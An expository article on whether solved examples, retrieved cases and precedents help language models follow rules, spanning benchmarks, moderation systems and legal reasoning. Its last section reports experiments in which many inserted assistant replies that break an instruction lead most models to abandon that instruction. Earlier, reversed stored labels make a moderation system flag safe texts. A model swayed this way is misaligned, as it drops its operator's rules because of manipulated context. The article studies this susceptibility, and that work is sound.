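One problem includes a bag that weighs 98 pounds and measures 64 inches (its length, width and height added together). The weight surcharge is $200 and the size surcharge is $30. The airline charges only the higher of the two on top of the base fee, but models often added them to get $230. Suppose this bag involves four rules: the base fee, the two surcharges and the instruction to take the higher one. A model that adds the surcharges has applied three of the four. RuleArena would score it with these measures:

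$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant rules applied}}{\text{relevant rules}} = \frac{3}{4} \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{\text{rules applied correctly}}{\text{rules applied}} = \frac{3}{3}$$

Precision, the share of applied rules that are relevant, is also 100% here. Accuracy is 0 because the final amount is wrong. A partly correct answer scores 0 on accuracy, as it does on strict adherence. GPT-4o extracted the applied rules from the models' answers, so its errors could affect every measure except accuracy.

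### What one solved example changed

The example raised recall and accuracy on the easiest and hardest baggage problems for all six models. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the example, then with it.

| Model | Recall, easiest | Accuracy, easiest | Recall, hardest | Accuracy, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 55.8 → 78.7% | 1 → 17% | 57.8 → 81.5% | 0 → 1% |
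| Qwen-2.5 72B | 58.6 → 90.8% | 1 → 19% | 54.4 → 90.4% | 0 → 1% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 60.4 → 92.1% | 3 → 32% | 57.0 → 94.6% | 1 → 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 → 87.1% | 4 → 29% | 64.6 → 71.8% | 1 → 11% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 → 88.5% | 2 → 32% | 54.8 → 79.8% | 0 → 5% |
| o1-preview | 88.8 → 91.1% | 54 → 63% | 85.5 → 92.9% | 21 → 46% |

Llama-3.1 405B learned which rules to apply on the hardest problems as well as on the easiest, but it still got nearly all the hardest ones wrong. With the example, it applied rules correctly 87% of the time on those problems, and a passenger with many bags gives it many chances to make a mistake. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, applied rules correctly 96% of the time with or without the example, so the extra rules it applied were more likely to lead to a correct total.

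On the easiest tax problems, the models already applied nearly all the relevant rules, so most of the gain came from applying them correctly. Claude's correctness rose only from 96.4% to 97.9%, but its accuracy doubled from 32% to 64%. Small improvements in correctness compound over many steps, as they do when a model must meet several constraints at once. Over 30 independent steps, the same rise would increase the chance of a fully correct return from about 33% to 53%. The example had no such effect on the hardest tax problems, where every model except o1-preview scored 0% with and without it.

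Some of the remaining errors were in arithmetic. When GPT-4o was given the baggage example and wrote a program to do the calculation, its accuracy rose from 32% to 44% on the easiest problems and from 16% to 33% on the middle level. It still got most problems wrong because it left rules out of its programs.

### Why the example backfired in basketball

The easy example also helped on the easiest basketball problems, but it lowered most models' accuracy on the hardest ones.

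| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 40 → 49% | 36 → 25% | 22 → 26% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 44 → 53% | 43 → 35% | 30 → 17% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 49 → 56% | 30 → 29% | 28 → 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 → 58% | 40 → 47% | 28 → 26% |
| GPT-4o | 40 → 40% | 26 → 28% | 24 → 20% |
| o1-preview | 44 → 58% | 47 → 40% | 24 → 20% |

The hardest level has only 46 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Llama-3.1 405B's accuracy on those problems fell by about eight points, even though it applied more of the relevant rules (recall rose from 29.7% to 46.1%) and its precision rose slightly.

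A model may mistake the steps in an easy example for the whole procedure. Suppose the shop also accepts faulty goods for two years. A solved example about an unwanted toaster on day 13 would show the assistant how to apply the 14-day limit, but not the rule about faults. If a customer then writes on day 60 about a kettle that has stopped working, an assistant that copied the example's steps would refuse the return, even though the rule that allows it is in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues consider a similar explanation plausible, and cite earlier work in which examples easier than the problem lowered performance.

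The basketball example did include some rarely needed rules, but their data point to a different problem, which is that an example can prompt models to use a rule without teaching them when it doesn't apply. Without the example, the models never applied the "over 38" rule, which concerns older players' contracts. With it, they applied the rule in 35% of the problems that needed it, and 76% of their uses were relevant. They also began to use a rule about how veteran free agents count towards a team's salary limit, but only 20% of those uses were relevant.

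It is easy to apply the wrong rule in basketball because, as *Beyond Similarity* (2026) points out, many of the league's rules differ only in boundary conditions, such as the type of contract or transaction. The paper's remedy is to have a model check each candidate rule separately and reject it unless its condition clearly holds. A second worked example, showing a rule that seems to apply but doesn't, might also help, much as the raincoat refusal helps the shop, but RuleArena did not test this.

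Misused rules may not explain the whole drop. The researchers could not trace the cause because their basketball answers had no step-by-step solutions. A model can get a basketball problem right by luck, since it only has to choose among a few teams and transactions or find no violation. Without the example, Qwen applied 31% of the relevant rules on the hardest problems and still got 30% of the answers right. Some of the correct answers it lost with the example may have been lucky guesses.

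### A convention the rules leave out

The baggage results depend partly on a convention that the prompt does not state. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the supplied rules do not settle which bags get a passenger's complimentary allowance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the allowance lets one bag weigh up to 70 pounds without a surcharge, while any other bag may weigh only 50. A passenger with bags of 45 and 65 pounds then avoids the surcharge only if the heavier bag gets the allowance. RuleArena's program applies the allowance to the bags where it saves the most, and a model that chooses differently gets no credit.

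A solved example that involved such a choice would reveal the convention, so accuracy would rise even if the model had become no better at applying the written rules. Showing unwritten practices is a legitimate use of examples, and the shop may have such practices too, but a benchmark score can't separate this effect from better use of the written rules.

The models in RuleArena are now old, and no one appears to have repeated its comparison on 2026 models. The baggage problems are still difficult, though. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) cites accuracies from 0% for Kimi K2 to 40% for GPT-5.1. By comparison, o1-preview averaged 37% across the three levels without an example and 55% with one, although the sets of problems may differ. *DeonticBench* (2026) reuses some of the baggage cases and has models translate the rules and the passenger's details into a logic program.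 None of this shows whether a solved example would still help a current model as much as it helped o1-preview.

### Sounding like an air traffic controller

Newer evidence comes from air traffic control, which has strict rules for wording. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the controller. The pilot's messages came from 36 exchanges on a real tour flight over San Francisco Bay. In half the runs, the prompt also included a transcript of a different flight. This example was the same each time, as in RuleArena.

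The researchers compared the models' replies with the real controller's using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. Suppose the controller says "contact Hayward Tower one two zero point two" and the model writes "contact Hayward Tower one two one point two". Seven of the eight words match in order, so the score is 0.875, but the model has given the pilot the wrong radio frequency.

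The example flight raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine models, by 0.016 on average (p = 0.008, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the example had no effect). GPT-5.5 also rated a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. Overall quality rose by only 0.036 on average (p = 0.55), with five of the nine models improving. The example made the wording more realistic, but there is no clear evidence that it made the replies better.

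Ghazanfari and colleagues also tested five versions of the written instructions, all of which included the same guide to standard radio wording. The table shows ROUGE-L scores when each model continued from its own earlier replies.

| Instructions | No example flight | With example flight |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's role only | 0.216 | 0.244 |
| Role and local conditions | 0.217 | 0.243 |
| Priorities added | 0.219 | 0.243 |
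| Strict rules added | 0.209 | 0.216 |
| More restrictions and sample exchanges | 0.167 | 0.159 |

The example flight helped most with the lightest instructions and slightly lowered the score with the heaviest. Under the heaviest instructions, models often answered just "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the score with the heaviest instructions and the example flight rose from 0.159 to 0.224. A model's own earlier replies, even bad ones, can evidently act as examples.

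Because the real replies contained wind and air-pressure readings, the models started giving such readings too. They had no source for the current values, so they invented the numbers. The judge's score for avoiding invented details fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

Across the experiment, the judge gave the models about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but 2.1 for operational correctness. An expert who checked 180 replies was more lenient but also rated correctness lowest. However, the expert could see the judge's scores, and the judge had rated only the replies most similar to the real ones. The study also used only one test flight.

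The lack of improvement in judged quality may be weak evidence about rules that a model can apply from the prompt alone. A controller's decision depends on live traffic and weather, which an example from a different flight cannot supply. The shop's customer states the number of days in the message, so the assistant already has the fact it needs, and an example of how to use that fact could help more.

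### Labelled posts beside a moderation policy

Content moderation is closer to the shop's situation, since a platform has a written policy and a large store of past decisions. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system of the same name that retrieves the two safe texts and two unsafe texts most similar to the new one, with a short explanation for each label. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for the task then classifies the new text.

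The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the system ranks every unsafe text above every safe one. On ordinary texts like those in its training data, Llama 3 scored 1.000 without retrieval, so retrieval could not improve the score, and it scored the same with it. When the researchers disguised the texts with typos, extra punctuation and similar tricks, the average score across disguised and undisguised texts was 0.908 without retrieval and 0.938 with it.

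Retrieval helped much more on unfamiliar data. On a collection called I2P++, Class-RAG scored 0.229 with its original store and 0.791 after the researchers added examples from the new data. Style may explain part of that gain. All the safe texts in I2P++ were image captions from a different collection, so the examples could have helped the model recognise captions rather than harmless requests.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared a written policy with examples, using recent models and 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. One set of prompts contained the full policy of about 3,000 words. The other contained brief definitions of the labels and ten typical posts for each, labelled with Bluesky's own decisions. The table shows results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of flagged posts that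 break the policy) and recall *R* (the share of violating posts that the model flags) as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Policy | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 53% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Policy | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Examples | 31% | 92% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Policy | 31% | 58% | 41% |
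| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 27% | 88% | 42% |

The F1 scores are similar with and without examples, but examples made two of the models flag more posts, both rightly and wrongly. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy, so small differences in the table mean little. Adding examples also roughly tripled the cost of using the two commercial models and made Gemma more than six times slower, because the example posts included images.

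The researchers didn't combine the examples with the full policy because the prompts would have been too long. The example labels were also imperfect. When they reviewed a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated, the researchers agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. A model that followed Bluesky's decisions exactly would therefore have been marked wrong on some of them.

Retrieving the most similar posts for each label worked much worse than using the same typical posts every time. The models flagged too many posts, particularly as "rude". This may be because an ordinary user's harmless joke resembled the rude examples more than the safe ones, which came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Balancing the labels, as Tang and colleagues did, doesn't help much if the safe examples come from a different kind of writer.

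### Can new labels change the policy?

If a model follows labelled examples, an operator might be able to change its policy by editing them. Chen and colleagues tested this by reversing every label in Class-RAG's store and removing the explanations. The system then classified 99.49% of the safe texts as unsafe, but only 12.29% of the unsafe texts as safe. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. In this system, examples could tighten the policy much more easily than relax it. Class-RAG was trained to follow retrieved examples, so a model without that training might respond less strongly.

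Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, tested a more realistic policy change on 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about conflict between men and women. A revised policy with new exceptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of them. Their system, CaseLaw, retrieves the 16 cases most similar to a new post, counts the labels of those that are similar enough, and assigns the most common one. A language model summarises each post before the search but does not make the final decision.

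After Lu and colleagues updated the stored labels, CaseLaw's average precision across four risk levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. Precision fell from 64.9% to 54.1% for a language model that retrieved examples from an unchanged store. Class-RAG also lets operators edit its store, but its precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, perhaps because fine-tuning had built the old policy into its weights. The systems differ in more than their stored labels, so these comparisons don't show how well an ordinary language model would adapt if it saw the updated examples. The researchers were also testing their own system on data from their own platform.

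Updating the store avoids retraining, but if the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed new labels. The search also has to compare the right features. In a separate test on 2,000 posts, CaseLaw's precision on safe posts was 66.0% when it embedded the original text and 85.6% when it first extracted the main claim and the phrases that might break the policy. Without a similar step, the two kettles returned on days 9 and 12 could still outweigh the old toaster case, even if the shop relabelled that case as a refusal.

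## Can past decisions themselves serve as the rule?

To relabel its stored posts, as Lu and colleagues did, a platform needs a written policy that determines the new labels. Sometimes there is no such policy. Suppose the shop has no written rule for faulty goods, and the 14-day limit doesn't mention them. Staff have already decided a few of these returns, though, and customers expect the next decision to match. Common-law courts have a similar obligation to follow earlier decisions on similar facts. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have tried to define this obligation precisely enough for a program to check it.

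### Factors for each side

One of the first such programs was HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in a 1990 book. It generated arguments for trade secret disputes, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. Law students used its successor, CATO, to learn to argue from cases. CATO describes each case by its factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26. The table shows four of them in two invented cases.

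| Factor | Favours | Precedent (plaintiff won) | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| Others could learn the information by taking the product apart | Defendant | No | Yes |

The two sides then argue in turn, in a pattern that *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) sets out:

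1. The plaintiff cites the precedent, which shares two factors with the new case. The more of the new case's factors a precedent shares, the more "on point" it is.
2. The defendant can answer with a counterexample, which is a case that the defendant's side won and that is at least as on point. The defendant can also distinguish the precedent, by pointing out that this plaintiff took no security measures and that this product gives its secret away.
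3. The plaintiff can downplay a distinction. The nondisclosure agreement also shows an effort to keep the information secret, so it can stand in for the missing security measures. CATO allows this only when both factors support the same broader concern in its hierarchy.

Not every difference between two cases is a distinction. If the new defendant had also bribed an employee, that difference would only strengthen the plaintiff's argument.

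### Each decision sets a priority

These moves give both sides something to argue, but they don't determine when a court has no choice. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) proposed the reason model as an answer, and *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) then connected it to earlier work on factors. In this model, a decision records which reason won and which opposing factors it outweighed. Later decisions must be consistent with all the priorities recorded so far.

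Suppose the shop once refunded a faulty kettle, which the customer had opened, because it was faulty. "Faulty" favours the customer and "opened" favours the shop, so the decision sets the priority

$$\{\text{faulty}\} > \{\text{opened}\}.$$

A customer now brings back a faulty, opened toaster within 14 days. The shop must refund it, because the only factor in the shop's favour is "opened", and refusing would mean ranking "opened" above "faulty", which contradicts the first decision.

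Another customer brings back a faulty, opened kettle on day 20. The shop could refuse a refund because "opened" and "late" together outweigh "faulty". Nobody has weighed that pair against "faulty" before, so a refusal would be consistent with the first decision. A refund would be consistent too, so the shop is free to choose either.

In general, let *R* be the reason that won in the precedent and *L* the set of factors on the losing side. Let *F* be all the factors in the new case and *O* those that oppose the precedent's outcome. The precedent forces the same outcome if

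$$R \subseteq F \quad\text{and}\quad O \subseteq L,$$

which means that the old reason is present and nothing new counts against it. A program can check this as easily as it checks a word limit, provided that somebody has listed the factors.

The shop's choice on day 20 sets a new priority, and the reason it gives determines which later cases that priority covers. If it refuses because the return is late, then "late" alone outweighs "faulty", and the shop must also refuse a faulty kettle that comes back late but unopened. If it refuses because the kettle is both opened and late, it can still accept or refuse the unopened one. Horty and Bench-Capon make the same point about courts, which can leave later courts more freedom by including more factors in their reasons.

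An earlier theory, the result model, ignores the stated reason, so a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side in every respect. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case of the reason model in which the reason includes every factor that favored the winner. If the first customer also had a receipt, a later customer without one could not rely on that refund under the result model, but could under the reason model, because the shop gave the refund for the fault, not the receipt.

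Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a rule. Lamond (2005), in *Do precedents create rules?*, argues that it doesn't, because courts can distinguish a precedent in a way they can't distinguish a statute. In his view, a precedent gives later courts a special kind of reason, and they must treat the earlier decision as correct on its own facts. Horty and Bench-Capon keep the word "rule" but allow exceptions. Both views imply that the shop's first refund settles less than a written rule to refund all faulty goods, which would also have covered the kettle on day 20.

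### Nearly the same words

The similarity searches described earlier don't make this distinction. Take three messages:

- Precedent: "The kettle is faulty and I have opened the box. I bought it 9 days ago."
- Late return: "The kettle is faulty and I have opened the box. I bought it 20 days ago."
- Return in time: "I unpacked my toaster today, a week after buying it, and found it broken."

If each message is represented by its word counts, the message about the late kettle return has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the precedent, while the one about the toaster returned in time has only 0.28. Yet the precedent settles the toaster case and doesn't settle the late kettle case. An embedding model would rate the toaster message higher than 0.28, but it would presumably still treat the two kettle messages as nearly identical.

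### Can language models distinguish precedents?

Early work with language models concentrated on finding cases. *CBR-RAG* reports that retrieved cases significantly improved a model's answers to legal questions. According to the summary in *NitiBench* (2025), a benchmark for Thai law, *CBR-RAG* compared three embedding models and three ways of matching a question to the stored cases. The best combination was the AnglEBERT embedding model with a hybrid of the other two matching methods. These results concern answer quality and don't show whether a model can tell that a retrieved precedent doesn't apply.

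Newer tests measure this skill directly. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of judicial tasks, requires a model to separate the leading precedents in a set of retrieved cases from those that are only superficially similar. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) divides the skill into three tasks, using CATO's factors and hierarchy. Each task has 253 invented pairs of cases with four factors per case, and a program computed the correct answers from formal definitions.

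The first task was to list all the distinctions between two cases, and every model got every pair right. The second was to analyse one distinction. A party can downplay it if the case that lacks the factor has another factor that effectively supports the same concern for the same side, as the nondisclosure agreement did in the earlier example. A party can emphasise it if some concern has no such substitute. A strong factor on the other side can block weak support. A distinction may affect several concerns, so it can sometimes be both emphasised and downplayed.

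The third task was to find all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other can't downplay.

| Model | Analyse one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 30.0% | 0% |

GPT-5 did best on the second task, at 92.1%, but the highest score on the third was Qwen3's 34.0%. Part of the drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If a pair has four distinctions and a model judges each correctly 78.7% of the time, it would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to Qwen3's result. The same calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 must also have had trouble putting the steps together.

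In one printed error, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b concluded that a distinction was significant because the precedent had nothing to offset it. The model had missed a branch of the hierarchy through which another factor in the precedent supported the same legal issue.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens when wrong and 3,081 when right. The researchers suggest that the models overthink, but harder pairs would probably produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

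The test also gave the models a list of factors, whereas a lawyer or a shop assistant has to find them in a text. Horty and Bench-Capon note that judges rarely name the factors they rely on. Zhang and Ashley looked for factors inside three small models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the models' internal activity during the reading of short invented passages, most of them written to express one factor. One such passage describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive without access controls.

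The probes detected all 26 factors almost perfectly in passages they had not trained on. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the models may encode little more than typical wording. The difficult pairs of factors in CATO differ only slightly. For example, one factor applies if somebody could learn the secret by taking the product apart, and another if the defendant actually did so.

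### A program weighs the cases

A system can have a language model read the cases and a program reason about them. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tested this on invented credit card applications. They used five factors favouring approval, such as stable employment, and five favouring rejection, such as a limited credit history.

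Their method differs from the reason model. It starts from a default outcome, and an old case counts only if the new application has all of its factors. An old case with the opposite outcome overturns the default, unless a more specific old case overturns that old case in turn. Suppose the bank rejected one applicant with a limited credit history and approved another with a limited history, a low income and stable employment. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. Only the first old case counts, so the bank rejects the application whatever the default.

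In the divided system, AAM-CBR, a language model reads each old case, judges whether it counts and extracts its factors. A program then applies the method. For comparison, the researchers put ten old cases and a new one into a single prompt and asked the model for the outcome, with or without an explanation of the method. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o, averaged over the two possible defaults. The last row is a rough estimate of how often a program would be right if it always answered the opposite of the default, assuming that half of the old cases were approvals.

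| Factors in the new case | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no method explained | 57% | 66% | 54% | 48% | 49% |
| Single prompt, method explained | 59% | 65% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
| AAM-CBR | 35% | 45% | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| Always the opposite of the default | 27% | 48% | 74% | 94% | almost 100% |

The paper's abstract states that AAM-CBR beats the single prompt only when the new case has more factors, and that language models struggle as the number of factors grows. These statements seem to conflict, because AAM-CBR also uses a language model. They are consistent if the second refers only to the single prompt, which got worse while AAM-CBR improved.

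The improvement isn't good evidence of better reasoning, though. When a new application has all ten factors, every old case counts, so a model that answers "yes" for every case is right each time. With six factors, only about 6% of old cases count. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues noticed that the models answered "yes" too often. Each old case that wrongly counts can overturn the default, which would explain why AAM-CBR's scores are so close to the last row.

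The single prompt's decline is hard to interpret for the same reason. As factors are added, the correct answer shifts from usually keeping the default to nearly always reversing it. With ten factors and no explanation of the method, GPT-4o seems to have rejected about four in five applications under either default. An experiment that kept the share of relevant old cases constant could separate the effect of adding factors from the effect of this shift.

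The models sometimes counted the factors on each side, even when instructed to disregard which side a factor favoured. Counting is also wrong in the reason model. Horty and Bench-Capon point out that one factor may outweigh several, and that the number of factors depends on how the analyst divides up the facts. If the shop recorded a torn box and a missing seal as two factors instead of one factor, "opened", the customer's claim would be no weaker.

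### A store of judgements about AI answers

Some researchers propose to guide AI systems with decided cases in much the same way. AI companies often train or prompt their models with general principles, such as being helpful and harmless. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, suggest adding a store of specific questions, each with people's judgements about which kinds of answer are appropriate. They tried out parts of the process on legal advice:

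1. They collected 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be.
2. They asked 20 legal experts from the US and UK which details affect how an AI should answer. For the game company, these included whether children play the games and whether its advertisers collect data.
3. They had GPT-4 vary one detail at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it independently, and in a third they share it with the company.
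4. They planned for members of the public to rate five kinds of response to each question, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and to correct the questions that GPT-4 wrote.

The third step produces nearly identical questions that may need different answers, and similarity search is weakest on such questions. The paper is a proposal, however, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether the cases changed a model's behaviour.

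### Cases that bind and cases that only advise

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested people and GPT-4 Turbo on five tasks. In two, they rated how toxic social media posts were, and the correct answer was the average rating from a particular group of people. In the other three, they decided whether to keep or remove comments from a Reddit forum, and the correct answer was what the forum's moderators had done.

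One condition used written guidelines, and the other used 15 similar past cases with their decisions. The person or model marked each past case as a precedent or not applicable, and the selected precedents determined the final decision. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with cases than with guidelines.

| Task | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had often seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
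| Toxicity, raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The toxicity result arose partly because both groups of raters had the same guidelines, which could not show how the groups differed, while the past cases came with each group's own ratings. The tests with people were also small, covering only ten comments for r/Coronavirus.

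After reading the cases, participants also gave a final decision that did not have to follow the cases they had selected. In four of the five tasks, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, and the cases helped significantly only when they were binding. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask others to judge their conflicts. There, free decisions beat guideline-based ones by 20 points, and binding ones did not. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because the forum tolerates ambiguous posts.

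They could not run the free version with GPT-4 Turbo because the prompt would have been too long. A standard retrieval system resembles that version, since the model is given past cases and then makes the decision itself. If the result for people carries over to models, the shop would do better to have its assistant choose the applicable cases and let a program derive the decision from them. The program would also have to test for new opposing factors. Otherwise the assistant might select the first kettle as a precedent for the one on day 20, and the program would order a refund that the shop was free to refuse.

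### Should decided cases govern?

The main argument for using cases is that they settle vague terms. If a policy accepts only "unused" goods, it may be unclear whether a kettle that has boiled water once qualifies, but a single decision resolves the question. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that people can also agree on a case when they disagree about principles. For example, two managers can agree to refund a faulty kettle even if one wants to be fair and the other wants to avoid a bad review.

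Under the reason model, the reason for a decision determines which later cases it covers, so this kind of agreement leaves the decision's scope unclear. If the managers never agree on a reason, staff don't know whether to refund a faulty kettle for a customer who is unlikely to write a review. Chen and Zhang's method has the same problem, since it records that a past case applies but not why.

Critics can object that whoever selects the cases controls the policy. Feng and colleagues chose the first questions and wrote the five kinds of response that the public would rate. They acknowledge that case law is mainly a Western practice and want to involve experts from other legal traditions. A defender can reply that somebody has to write principles too, and that outsiders can dispute a specific decision more easily than a general phrase. This is true of the cases in the store, but it doesn't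 help anyone notice a type of case the organisers never included.

Past decisions can also contradict each other. One employee might refund a faulty, opened kettle without a receipt, while another refuses a refund for a faulty, opened kettle to a customer who has one. If a third customer then brings in a faulty, opened kettle with a receipt, the first decision requires a refund, because this claim is stronger than the one that succeeded, and the second requires a refusal. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) analyses conflicts of this kind and resolves them by the date of each decision and the rank of the court. The shop could prefer a manager's decision to a trainee's, but only if its records show who decided and when. Written rules can conflict as well, but a collection of past decisions that grows by several a day will probably produce more contradictions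 unless somebody checks each new decision against the old ones.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that past decisions preserve the biases of the people who made them. If moderators removed rude jokes more often when they came from newcomers, a system that follows their decisions will do the same. Chen and Zhang's accuracy scores could not show this bias, because they count agreement with the moderators as correct. Listing the factors a program may use offers some protection, since it can't weigh a customer's surname if surnames aren't listed, but a listed factor such as a postcode can still stand in for an excluded one.

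Defenders might answer that courts can overrule a bad precedent. But only some courts have that power, and the others must follow the precedent or find a relevant difference in the new case. A shop that treats its old decisions as binding would also need someone with the authority to cancel one. Otherwise, an employee who thinks the first refund was a mistake would still have to refund the next faulty, opened kettle.

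## What happens when examples or retrieved documents conflict with the instructions?

A shop may treat its old decisions as binding where it has no written rule. For ordinary returns it has a 14-day limit, and it wants the assistant to follow that limit whatever the retrieved cases show. Researchers have tested such conflicts by giving a model a short instruction followed by a series of replies that break it. Many models stopped following the instruction after a few of these replies, though one rarely did. A model can also miss an instruction when the prompt contains retrieved documents, even if they don't contradict it.

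### Up to 50 replies against one instruction

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction and a conversation in which the assistant appeared to have ignored it. In one version, the user asks for the answer "USA" to every question, then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The researchers insert the reply "EU" and repeat this with new questions for 1 to 50 turns. The model then answers one last question itself. "USA" counts as following the instruction, and "EU" as following the pattern.

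Five of the main instructions asked for a fixed phrase like this one. Eight asked for a full response of a certain kind, such as a translation into Russian when the inserted replies were in French, or code in JavaScript when they were in Python. On average, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time for fixed phrases and 43% for full responses. For eight of the 13 models, the table shows the number of contrary turns at which the model first followed the instruction half the time or less.

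| Model | Fixed phrase | Turns to reach half | Full response | Turns to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

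Few models scored close to the 27% average. Eight of the 13 scored 13% or less on fixed phrases, while the two Llama models scored 99% and 89%. The averages also depend on the conversation lengths the researchers chose. Half of their 12 lengths had eight turns or fewer, so a model that followed the instructions in conversations of up to three turns, but never in longer ones, would score 25%.

More capable models weren't reliably better at this. Scores on a test of hard science questions and a test of instruction-following did not significantly predict which models kept to the instructions, although the instruction-following score came close to significance for full responses (p = 0.052). Training made more difference. For OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) raised the score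 on full responses from 4% to 22%. A further stage of reinforcement learning did not raise it any more.

### Repeated words are harder to resist

Full responses differ from fixed phrases in two ways. The model has to read the question to write a full response, and the inserted replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these differences with two further tests on three models. In the first, the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", but the inserted reply was always "economics". In the second, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals while the inserted replies were about geography, or the other way round.

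| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Sort the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Full responses from the main experiment | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Sorting the questions helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 only a little, while varied text helped a lot. The researchers suggest that the attention heads that copy earlier text can easily copy a repeated word, but they did not look inside the models to check.

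Varied output doesn't help every model follow the instruction. Llama 3.3 followed it less often when the replies varied. In the main experiment, 11 of the 13 models did better on full responses than on fixed phrases, but both Llama models did worse.

The shop's assistant might be affected in both ways. Its replies to customers vary, but the decision it sends to the refund program is a single word. If every retrieved case contains `"decision": "accept"`, the assistant may be more likely to follow that pattern in the decision than in its written reply. It could then explain the 14-day limit to the customer and still approve the refund.

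### Instructions that fit a model's training

In two pairs of fixed phrases, models followed the instruction more often when the phrase it required agreed with what they learn in training. They followed the instruction to answer "I love being helpful" 32% of the time when the inserted replies were "I hate being helpful", and 18% of the time when the two phrases were swapped. The rates were 33% for "The earth is round" and 23% for "The earth is flat".

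Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for much of this difference. Across both pairs, it followed 87% of the instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that did not. When it was instructed to claim that the earth is flat, every inserted reply was true, so the pattern and the model's training both conflicted with the instruction.

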